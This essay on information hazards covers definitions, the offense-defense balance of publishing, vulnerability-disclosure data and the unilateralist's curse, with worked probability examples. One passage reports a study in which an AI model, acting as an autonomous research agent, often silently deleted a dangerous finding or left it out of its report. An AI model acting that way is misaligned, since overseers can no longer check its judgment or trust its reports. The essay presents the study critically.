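# Norms for discussing and reviewing information hazards with critics and experts

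## What an information hazard is and why it is hard to discuss

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may harm someone or enable harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined the term, which people who work on pandemics, computer security and artificial intelligence now use, many of them shortening it to "infohazard", when they argue about whether to publish something. These arguments are hard to settle because someone has to see the information to judge whether it is dangerous, and showing it to each new person spreads it further.

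### What the definition takes in

The information must be true. Bostrom leaves aside harm from falsehoods, such as a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because many of the ways false information hurts people are obvious. He also leaves aside commands. A dictator who orders an invasion spreads information that does enormous harm, but the harm comes from the order.

Often nobody yet knows whether a claim is true. Commenters on *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, call such claims "infohazardous if true". One objected that some possibilities cause pain even to people who accept that they may never happen, and gave the example of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that upset some readers. The distress can be real, but if the term "information hazard" includes it, any frightening story becomes an information hazard, and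 nobody has a reason to ask whether the story is correct.

The definition also refers to a risk, so the harm need not be certain. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer that tries to clear up misuse of the term, notes that researchers can create an information hazard by publishing work on something that might well be dangerous, even if it later proves harmless. It advises people with no specific reason to expect harm to use only the term "potential information hazard", and not to apply the label to all biological research. Its author adds in the comments that a risk of some harm is different from harm on balance. Someone can therefore call a result an information hazard and still want it published if the benefits are large enough.

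An information hazard may hurt the person who learns the fact. Bostrom imagines a mother on her deathbed whose only son has just died in a distant war. She will die in peace unless the letter with the news reaches her in time, in which case she will spend her last days in despair. In the cases that worry biologists and security researchers, the victims are other people, and the person who learns the fact may even profit from it.

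Some writers want to define the word more narrowly. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes reserving "infohazard" for things the hearer would ask not to be told, and calling information that harms society at large an "exfohazard". He worries that "infohazard" has picked up mystical connotations that colour mundane claims of danger. He has a point about the connotations, because facts that endanger the knower by their very nature are rare in reality and found mostly in fiction. *Can knowledge hurt you?* reports that the researcher Anders Sandberg calls these "direct information hazards", and illustrates them with the Monty Python sketch about a joke so funny that people die of it. But a reply to Yudkowsky notes that people in biodefence already use the broad sense, and the biosecurity literature supports this. For example, Lewis,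 Millett and colleagues (2018) adopt Bostrom's definition nearly word for word in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*.

The difference between harm to the knower and harm to others matters for another reason, which *infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept*, another LessWrong post, works out with a standard result from decision theory. Take an ideally rational agent who must choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *w*, and let *u* measure how well the action turns out. Before choosing, the agent may or may not get to see some observation *o*. Then

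$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid o)\,u(w,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_w P(w)\,u(w,a).$$

The left side is what the agent can expect if it looks first, and the right side is what it can expect if it chooses blind. Looking first can't be worse on average, because the agent can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway. Actual people can't ignore everything they learn, such as how a film ends. The post also describes an exception for groups. Two friends who can't reach each other will both go to the only café they know, but if they see an advertisement for a second one, they may miss each other. Still, the result is a reason to be suspicious when someone withholds information from you for your own good, since it is hard to tell that person from one who simply wants to know more than you do. The result doesn't justify that suspicion when the worry is that you, or somebody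 you tell, might hurt a third party.

### Secrets and offensive ideas

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards covers more than most people mean by the term. It includes the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property, as well as embarrassment and disappointment. A narrower sense works better for deciding whether publication would endanger people. It excludes information that a company guards only for profit and ideas that offend people without making anyone better able to injure them.

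*Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) offers a way to distinguish trade secrets from information hazards. It separates information over which particular people hold rights from information that it would be wrong for anybody to spread. The owner of a secret recipe can permit its publication, but no owner's permission would make it acceptable to publish the design of a weapon. This test is better than the definition given by a commenter under the decision theory post, who remarks that we already have a word, "secret", for information that helps B and hurts A. That definition also covers a method for making a weapon, which helps one person at another's expense.

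The same paper then limits the dangerous class to information whose use is always wrong. This is too strict, because hardly anything in biology would qualify. Lewis and colleagues find no "bright lines" between information that could only do harm and information that anyone may freely have, because the knowledge that helps a defender design a drug can also help an attacker get around it. A result that looks dangerous may also be useful as a warning.

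A company can withhold details of an AI system both because they are dangerous and because a rival could use them, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of research practice that treats information hazard and commercial confidentiality as distinct limits on openness, with a separate procedure for ruling on claims of hazard. Under this code, the company would at least have to say which reason it is relying on.

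### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom distinguishes between information hazards at different levels of detail. A data hazard is a risk from specific details, such as a design or a sequence. If parents keep the biscuits in a cupboard with a four-digit lock, the code is a data hazard. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without the details needed to act on it. An example is mentioning to the children that the cupboard door comes off if they unscrew its hinges, because they can then get in without the code. Sometimes the bare fact that something can be done is enough to create a hazard, as Bostrom notes of the first nuclear bomb, because others learn that the effort will be worthwhile.

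An attention hazard is a risk from drawing notice to something dangerous that is already available. People tend to underrate this risk because they assume that information can do no further harm once it is public. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes what happened after a team built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Specialists had long known that this sort of work was feasible, but most other people had not made the connection until news articles made it for them. When Esvelt mentions hazardous material that anyone can find online, he leaves out the citations and tells the reader that the omission is deliberate.

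Warnings can have the same effect. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Clumsy censorship can also backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having.

Bostrom aimed to catalogue possible harms, not to estimate how common or serious they are or compare them with the benefits of knowledge, and he puts the policy implications "beyond the scope" of his paper. He does say that in many cases the best response is no response, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He also suggests that the strongest argument for an uncompromising commitment to openness might rest on an information hazard, because the norm of truth-telling may weaken if people see convenient exceptions to it.

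### Why checking is a problem

Suppose a researcher believes she has found something dangerous. The finding may be false, true but harmless (perhaps because the misuse she has in mind wouldn't work), or true and dangerous. She should respond differently in each case, but she is badly placed to tell which one she is in. She usually needs help from people with other expertise and no stake in the discovery, and each person she tells adds to the risk that the information gets out.

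The risk of a leak grows quickly as more people are told. If each person has an independent 2 percent chance of passing the secret on (an illustrative figure), telling ten people gives about an 18 percent chance of at least one leak, and telling fifty gives about 64 percent.

Withholding information can also cause harm. In 2013, researchers reported in two papers that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, which they argued differed substantially from the seven known types and resisted the existing antitoxins. Because no antitoxin yet existed, the journal let them publish without depositing the genetic sequence in a public database. Lewis and colleagues, who recount the case, credit the researchers with trying to act responsibly. But restricting access to the sequence and the toxin because of the claimed danger also limited how many groups could work on a treatment or check the claim.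 When other laboratories did receive strains of the organism, their results contradicted the earlier findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

How hard an information hazard is to discuss depends on its kind. With a data hazard, the researcher can often describe her concern without sharing the data. With an idea hazard, stating the question may reveal the answer. With an attention hazard, the discussion itself is the problem, because a public argument over whether a result should have been published can draw more attention to it than the publication did.

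Experts also don't agree on what to look for. *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 study of life scientists' attitudes, found that most participants had considered the risks of releasing information less than once a year and had received no formal instruction about it. The study also cites forthcoming work in which experts disagreed widely about how much of synthetic biology is dual-use, meaning open to both good and harmful purposes. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes a similar problem within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members fund and staff a fair amount of work on pandemics. Senior people there have different thresholds for what counts as hazardous, and they find it hard to correct a junior colleague without spreading the information they want kept quiet, so junior people defer without hearing the reasons.

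Outsiders get even less information. The post gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators. Buying enough for 1 percent of the world's population, at $500 each, would cost about $40 billion. Anyone asked to pay that will want to know exactly which disaster the respirators are for, but advocates feel unable to answer in detail. One professor who was broadly sympathetic to the movement said he couldn't see how its biosecurity people expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss. A grantmaker who replied to the post conceded that even the question of what counts as an infohazard may be hazardous. The grantmaker also admitted that much of the field's opacity has more ordinary causes, such as lack of time and worries about relations with donors, and those are easier to fix.

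Secrecy doesn't explain every unchecked claim, though. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This is thin evidence, since it comes from ten papers and a single coder, but it fits the common experience that checking is rare unless somebody arranges it.

### The parties and the options

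The discoverer is the first to decide who hears of the finding. Reviewers see some or all of the details and judge whether the claim is true and how dangerous it is. Critics dispute the claim, its danger or the decision to restrict it, often without having seen the details. The public suffers the consequences of both misuse and needless secrecy, and seldom has a say in either.

AI models may now discover hazardous information themselves. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, told four AI models that they were autonomous research agents with a verified finding, that a report was the only message they could send, and that such reports often leaked to the military. The prompt never called the finding dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports, and in 57 percent of the episodes it deleted the result and did not report it.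 The other three models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding and always said so when they did. The scenario is artificial, and the line about the military strongly encourages models to withhold the finding. But if a model deletes the only copy of a result without telling anyone, nobody can check whether it judged the danger correctly.

Someone who discovers a possible information hazard can choose to tell nobody. In a closed review, selected people assess the claim and agree not to pass it on. Under an embargo, those who know a result keep it from the public for an agreed period, often to give the people who can repair a weakness time to do so. Partial disclosure releases only some of the result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants favoured this approach for models of AI risk, with general insights circulated widely and detailed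 scenarios shared with trusted technical bodies. Full publication makes the whole result available to everyone, including critics and adversaries.

*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) combines three measures for biology. It recommends that institutions and journals review manuscripts on high-consequence methods before submission, that publishers and agencies agree on criteria for cutting or delaying particular details, and that genuine researchers get access to high-risk datasets through platforms that log who has viewed which data.

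Which options are useful depends on the case. *Random Developer's Shortform* (Random Developer, 2025) describes the custom in computer security of first telling the people who can fix a bug, then telling the public if they don't fix it in reasonable time. The writer thinks this has mostly worked well, but it assumes that someone can fix the problem. Many weaknesses in the physical world have no fix, or only a very expensive one, so an embargo on discussing them may end with the danger unchanged.

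## When publication does more harm than good

Anyone deciding whether to publish a dangerous result has to compare how much it would help people who might misuse it with how much it would help people defending against misuse. Often both groups get the same facts. The work's ordinary scientific value, such as a better understanding of a disease, also counts in favour of publishing, and can be large enough to justify a paper that makes the world slightly less safe.

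The harm done by publishing information depends on how much it adds to what people already know and how soon others would have found it anyway. A dull technical detail that gives attackers the one step they were missing may therefore do much more harm than an alarming fact that every plausible attacker already knows.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that publishing a result raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, and that the disaster would cause 1,000,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 500 units a year. Suppose also that defenders who read the paper can prevent 300 units of harm a year. Leaving scientific value aside, publication does 200 units more harm than good each year. If the chance rises by only 0.02 points, the expected harm is 200 units, and publication does 100 units more good than harm. The harm and benefit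 are equal when the chance rises by 0.03 points.

Nobody could tell these cases apart by observation. A rise of 0.05 points means one extra disaster every 2,000 years on average, and a rise of 0.02 points means one every 5,000 years. The 300 units are easier to estimate, because one can at least ask vaccine developers or software companies what they would do with the result. The decision therefore depends on the size of the rise, which is the hardest number to check. Careful people will disagree about whether it is above or below 0.03, and this causes further trouble if any one of them can publish alone.

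Much of the uncertainty is about whether attackers would have got the result anyway. Let *H* be the expected harm if attackers could learn the result only from the publication, and *B* the benefit if defenders could learn it only there. Let *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>D</sub> be the chances that attackers and defenders would have got it without the publication. Then

$$\text{net benefit} = (1-q_D)\,B - (1-q_A)\,H.$$

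With harm *H* = 500 and benefit *B* = 300, a 60 percent chance that attackers would have got the result anyway cuts the harm to 200, and publication looks good. But if defenders also had a 60 percent chance of getting it, the benefit falls to 120 and publication looks bad again. Equal chances reduce harm and benefit by the same proportion, so the larger stays larger. "It would have come out anyway" can therefore justify an otherwise harmful publication only if attackers were more likely than defenders to get the result without it.

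### What decides which side gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that make a publication more useful to attackers or to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe apply to individual pieces of knowledge a concept from international relations, where scholars have studied how weapons such as the machine gun affect the relative ease of attacking and defending. They consider mainly deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of science, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth having.

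Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have learned its contents anyway, either by rediscovering them independently or by hearing of them from other attackers. Another research group might also publish the same result soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. If everyone excuses publication by pointing to the next group, the field will publish everything. This reasoning is sensible where researchers can agree on a common policy, but less convincing when the rival paper is about to appear and nobody can stop it, since holding back then changes almost nothing.

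Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to have found it themselves, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

Which attackers a publication helps depends on what the researcher releases. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of its text-generating model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. They showed that skilled people could rebuild it, but a propagandist without their skills would still have gained from the release. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone. An original insight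 mostly helps very capable people, ready-made code helps less capable ones, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train their own.

Defenders need to be able to act on what they learn. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Software flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than most scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find a given flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think that publishing software flaws often favours defence, at least once the company has had time to prepare a patch.

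In other fields, publishing a weakness helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and apartment buildings use. The only complete fix was for each building to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nobody has managed to make a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, so knowing more about how to make such a virus would help defenders less. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. If scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build shelters.

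Shevlane and Dafoe focused on AI and tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects generated speech or text may help, but attackers who have a copy of a detector can train their systems to evade it.

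### Weighing the danger in biology

Lewis and colleagues also note that attackers differ in skill. If the only plausible attackers are a few highly capable ones, researchers can share easily discovered dangers widely, because those attackers probably know them already or will find them. If there are many unskilled attackers, publicising even an easy discovery is risky, because many of them would never have made it. So when an expert says that anyone could have worked something out, that is reassuring only if the people who might misuse it could have done so too.

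They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A single piece matters less when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be a technique with many other uses, or the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, rather than the main result.

The mousepox case shows how far people can disagree about what a paper adds. In 2001 an Australian team working on the control of mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some readers feared that an attacker could make a smallpox virus that the vaccine doesn't protect against. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Other researchers at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable.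 If so, publication gave a skilled attacker little help, but these researchers took the predictability as a reason not to have done the experiment. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

Lewis and colleagues think that disclosure needs a stronger justification when the risk is a vaccine-resistant smallpox than it did for the supposedly new botulinum toxin. The worst likely outcome of publishing the toxin's sequence was a new terror weapon, whereas a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. The same rise in the probability of disaster therefore adds far more expected harm in the smallpox case.

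Withholding research can also do harm. In 2011 two laboratories had evidence that H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, could become transmissible between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. Publication might have helped someone build a dangerous strain, but people who monitor wild viruses need to know which changes to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors, in which case secrecy helps it by making dangerous natural strains harder to spot.

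They also say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger has worse consequences than overestimating it. The worked example narrowly supports this. Someone who thinks that 0.02 and 0.05 points are equally likely should use the average, 0.035, which gives an expected harm of 350 units against 300 saved, so she should not publish. But she would do better to find out which figure is right. If it is 0.05, she withholds the result, and if it is 0.02, she publishes and gains 100 units, so knowing the answer is worth 50 units a year on average. A perfect check is therefore worthwhile only if its drawbacks, including the risk that a reviewer leaks the result, amount to no more than that.

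### The case for openness

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two celebrated English locks, made by Bramah and Chubb, and started an argument about whether people should discuss lock-picking in public. The best-known defence of openness is a passage signed by Charles Tomlinson, the editor of Hobbs and George Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). "Rogues are very keen in their profession", he wrote, and they knew a good deal about picking locks long before locksmiths discussed it among themselves. He argued that if a lock is weaker than its buyers believe, dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit the weakness, so honest people should know about it too.

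Tomlinson drew a parallel with a recent scare about adulterated milk in London. Timid people had objected that the exposure would teach milkmen how to cheat, but the milkmen already knew how, so the exposure informed only their customers. He also expected open discussion to produce better locks, because it "stimulates curiosity, and curiosity stimulates invention".

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, made a similar idea a design rule. A cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. An army can't count on hiding a system that many people have to use, and it can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole system. A designer who follows the rule can also let strangers attack the system and then fix the weaknesses they find. Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for building locks and ciphers, but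 it assumes that somebody designed the system under attack and can change it. That isn't true of the human immune system, which nobody can replace when a weakness in it becomes public.

Tomlinson's argument depends on his claim that the rogues already knew. Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* includes a reply to Hobbs's admirers that disputes this. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained how to pick both locks nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people knew about it, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes". Then Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided they had the tools and dexterity. This is an attention hazard, since the method was already in print. The lock-pickers in the Goldilocks zone were those who had the tools and dexterity but had not read the encyclopaedia.

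### Attacks before and after a flaw is public

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) compared attacks on software flaws before and after the flaws were disclosed, using records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security products. The researchers took malicious files that exploited known flaws and looked up when each file had first appeared on one of these computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. In that period, 15 of the 18 flaws were used to attack fewer than 1,000 machines each. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

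Tomlinson was right that some rogues know first, but publication teaches many more, as his critic argued. It is less certain how much attacks increase, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards. More attacks also don't always mean more harm, because an attack on a patched machine fails. Advocates of full disclosure, who would publish a flaw even before a patch exists, expect the surge in attacks and count on it to make companies patch faster.

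More recent data confirm that attackers often move first. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, saw the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited about 29 percent of them on or before the day the flaw's entry appeared in the public CVE catalogue, up from 23.6 percent in 2024. The share fell back to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity). In these cases the catalogue entry can't have alerted the first attackers, but other public information might have. Garrity cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that some of the flaws had already appeared in public advisories.

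Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities vary widely. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from the security firm Rapid7. VulnCheck's median from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Mandiant, Google's security business, found that exploitation in 2025 began an average of 7 days before the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*), compared with 63 days after it in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

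I would not lean on any of these numbers heavily.

 

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found that most of the recorded exploitation dates were only the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw. More than a thousand of the dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also warn against averages that mix flaws exploited before a fix with flaws exploited after it. The average can show exploitation starting 7 days before the fix even when most of it started afterwards, if a few attacks started long before.

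Counting exploited flaws avoids some of these problems. Garrity found that the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while newly exploited flaws grew by 10 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, similar to 2024 and 2025. They apparently did not exploit most of the additional flaws, although evidence of exploitation can take months or years to surface.

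*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with Chinese firms that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, yet the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large firms outside China.

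This suggests that the firms were mostly finding flaws that attackers had not found, and that publishing them did not lead to a matching rise in attacks. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established", because so few firms had access. The result also comes from firms that could fix their own products, so it is weak evidence about publishing a danger that nobody can fix.

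Even in software, a patch protects only the people who install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In the meantime, defenders can watch for attacks if they have enough detail. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a tool that turns published attack code into rules for spotting the attack in a computer's logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, such code had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. The same code helps unskilled attackers during that gap, so releasing it favours defenders only if they use it quickly.

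Information about a software flaw often gets out before formal disclosure. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined about 32,000 flaws with a link to a fix on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 97 percent of cases, programmers had committed the fix before the flaw's catalogue entry appeared, by a median of 18 days. A skilled reader can often infer the flaw from the fix.

AI may be further reducing how much information an attacker needs. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what it was about. If this is common, others will quickly rediscover a vulnerability once a rumour of it spreads, and publishing the full details will add less to what attackers can do. The rumour itself will be more dangerous, because anyone with a capable enough model can turn an idea hazard into a data hazard.

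## Why one person should not decide alone

When several people hold the same dangerous result and any of them can publish it, it stays private only if they all hold back. The person who most favors publication therefore decides for the whole group, and is also the most likely to have overestimated its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a team working on an HIV vaccine that accidentally creates an airborne variant of the virus. Most of the team think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He may be as careful and well-meaning as his colleagues but have overestimated the value of publishing by more than they did. Similarly, the winner of an auction often pays too much because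 the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item was worth.

### Five people who can each publish

Let *V* be the true value of publishing a result: all the good it would do minus the harm. Each of *N* people makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nobody is biased towards or against publishing.

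Suppose that *V* = −1, so that publication would do more harm than good. One person acting alone publishes only if her error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that at least one of *N* such people publishes is

$$P = 1 - \Phi(1)^N,$$

where Φ(1) = 0.841 is the probability that one person's error is below +1. With five people this comes to 1 − 0.841<sup>5</sup> = 0.58. With ten it is 0.82, and with twenty 0.97. Each of the five gets the decision right about five times out of six, and yet the harmful result comes out more often than not.

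The curse does the most harm on average when a result is moderately harmful. If *V* = −3, people rarely make a large enough mistake to publish, and the chance that any of the five does is under 1 percent. If *V* is only just below zero, somebody will almost certainly publish, but little harm follows. The expected loss peaks at about *V* = −1, where the harm is roughly the size of a typical person's error. Disputes over whether a paper raises the yearly risk of a disaster by 0.02 or 0.05 percentage points are close to this peak, because the experts' uncertainty is about as large as the increase in risk they are estimating.

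The five can undo this effect if each requires more than a barely positive estimate before publishing. To bring the group's chance of a harmful publication back to 0.16, each must stay silent with probability 0.966, since 0.966<sup>5</sup> = 0.84. That means publishing only if the error exceeds 1.83, which puts the estimate above −1 + 1.83 = +0.83. This caution suppresses few valuable results. If *V* is +1, there is still about a 98 percent chance that at least one of the five has an estimate above +0.83.

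Experiments suggest that people left to themselves don't set a high enough threshold for acting alone. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight studies with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants who could impose an event on everyone often did so when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Fear of being the only one to blame sometimes stopped people from doing things that seemed desirable, but the tendency to act too readily was usually stronger. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of blame reduced this excess, which is mildly encouraging for results that only a handful of specialists hold. But the studies used imagined scenarios and economic games, and nobody's career depended on publishing.

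### Why a veto has the same flaw

Now suppose a result is worth publishing, with *V* = +1, but can appear only if all five reviewers approve. Each reviewer blocks it if his estimate is below zero, which again happens with probability 0.16. All five approve with probability 0.841<sup>5</sup> = 0.42, so the group suppresses the result 58 percent of the time.

The argument against lone publication therefore applies equally to lone vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two as the same problem with the sign reversed. In one of their examples, from Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Another is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. An institution that keeps adding safety reviewers who can each stop a paper will stop more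 and more good ones. In the symmetrical version of the correction, a reviewer who holds one of five vetoes should use it only if his estimate is below −0.83.

The two cases differ in that somebody can still publish a withheld result later, but nobody can recall a published one. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the curse is worse when the act is irreversible. This is a reason to tolerate some excess caution for a limited time, but it is a weak defence of a veto that nobody ever has to reconsider, because a result that stays hidden permanently is also lost.

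### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Someone who acts for the common good, and who could publish or block a result alone, should become less likely to do so, enough that the group as a whole no longer publishes or blocks too often. They describe three ways to follow the principle, and only one involves doing what the group decides, so it isn't a duty to agree with everyone else, despite its name.

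The most obvious remedy is to talk. If the five people pool their estimates and publish only when the average is positive, the typical error shrinks from 1 to 0.45 and the chance of publishing the harmful result falls to about 1 percent, far better than any of them could do alone. But people may still disagree after they have shared all the facts. Bostrom and colleagues briefly mention a worse difficulty for information hazards, which is that telling others may itself be the act in dispute.

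The risk of conferring depends on whom one talks to. People who already know a result can discuss it among themselves without spreading it, but they may have no safe way to find each other. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so an enormously powerful chain reaction might be possible. He guessed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell no one. Others may well have made the same vow, but none of them could have asked the rest for an opinion without giving the secret away. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

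A person who can't talk to the others can still correct her own estimate. Suppose two people both hold a result, and results of this kind have an average value of zero with a standard deviation of 1. She estimates the value at +0.54. The error in her estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, so she should halve the estimate, to +0.27. But her choice makes a difference only if the other person stays silent. If he applies the same standard as she does, his silence means that his estimate was below +0.54, which lowers her best guess by another 0.27, to zero. At that point she should be indifferent, so she should publish only if her estimate is above +0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to +1.

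This method needs no communication, so it doesn't spread the information, but she has to know how the other person decides whether to publish. If he would publish on any positive estimate, his silence is stronger evidence against publishing, and her bar should be about +0.84. If he would never publish anything, she learns nothing from his silence and can trust her own judgement. Most people in this position don't know how many others have the result, let alone what standards they apply, and Bostrom and colleagues think the full calculation will usually be infeasible. A rough version is still useful. Before publishing, she can ask why nobody else has. If others probably saw the result and thought it dangerous, she should trust her own estimate less. If they probably lacked the money or interest to look for it, their silence is only weak evidence of danger.

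The remaining option is to follow a group rule while keeping one's own opinion, which is to "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If the tallest person decides for everyone, the chance that the harmful result is released returns to 16 percent, because only one person's error matters. A majority vote of five people does much better, approving the harmful result 3 percent of the time and the valuable one 97 percent of the time, so it also keeps one person from blocking the valuable result. Where a real vote is impossible, each person can try to imagine how one would go.

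Scientists have sometimes set up such rules themselves. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research. Decades later, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse and to seek outside advice.

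In the simplest version of the vote that Bostrom and colleagues describe, everyone able to carry out the act takes part. They point out that this may bias the result by excluding people who lack the means only because they decided years ago that the act was a bad idea. In a field where making the dangerous thing takes years of specialised work, the voters would mostly be people who wanted to make it. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, because the country that views the research most favourably will permit it.

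### When the group is wrong

The calculations so far assume that people's errors are independent. Colleagues who trained together and read the same journals often make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source all five share. The chance that somebody publishes the harmful result then falls from 58 to 41 percent, because the five tend to be wrong on the same occasions. But the chance that a majority votes to publish it rises from 3 to 11 percent. Shared errors make the curse milder but the vote less reliable, so a unanimous panel of close colleagues deserves less confidence than an equally large panel whose members err independently.

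*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes an extreme case in which everyone in a population sees the decision of a "Senate" of one hundred people, who combine their own information as well as possible. Everyone else gives this decision more weight than their own weak evidence, so if the Senate is wrong, everyone is wrong, however large the population is. This can also happen without leaders. In the model in *Rational Groupthink* (2014), rational people watch each other's choices, and someone who sees the others repeatedly choose the wrong option gains a reason to choose it too. Silence about a result could spread in the same way, with each person taking everyone else's silence as a judgement when only the first few had thought about it.

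This is a serious problem for talking as a remedy, since people come to share mistakes by talking. The obvious precaution is for each person to write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* summarizes this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is nearly the same as Bostrom and colleagues' slogan.

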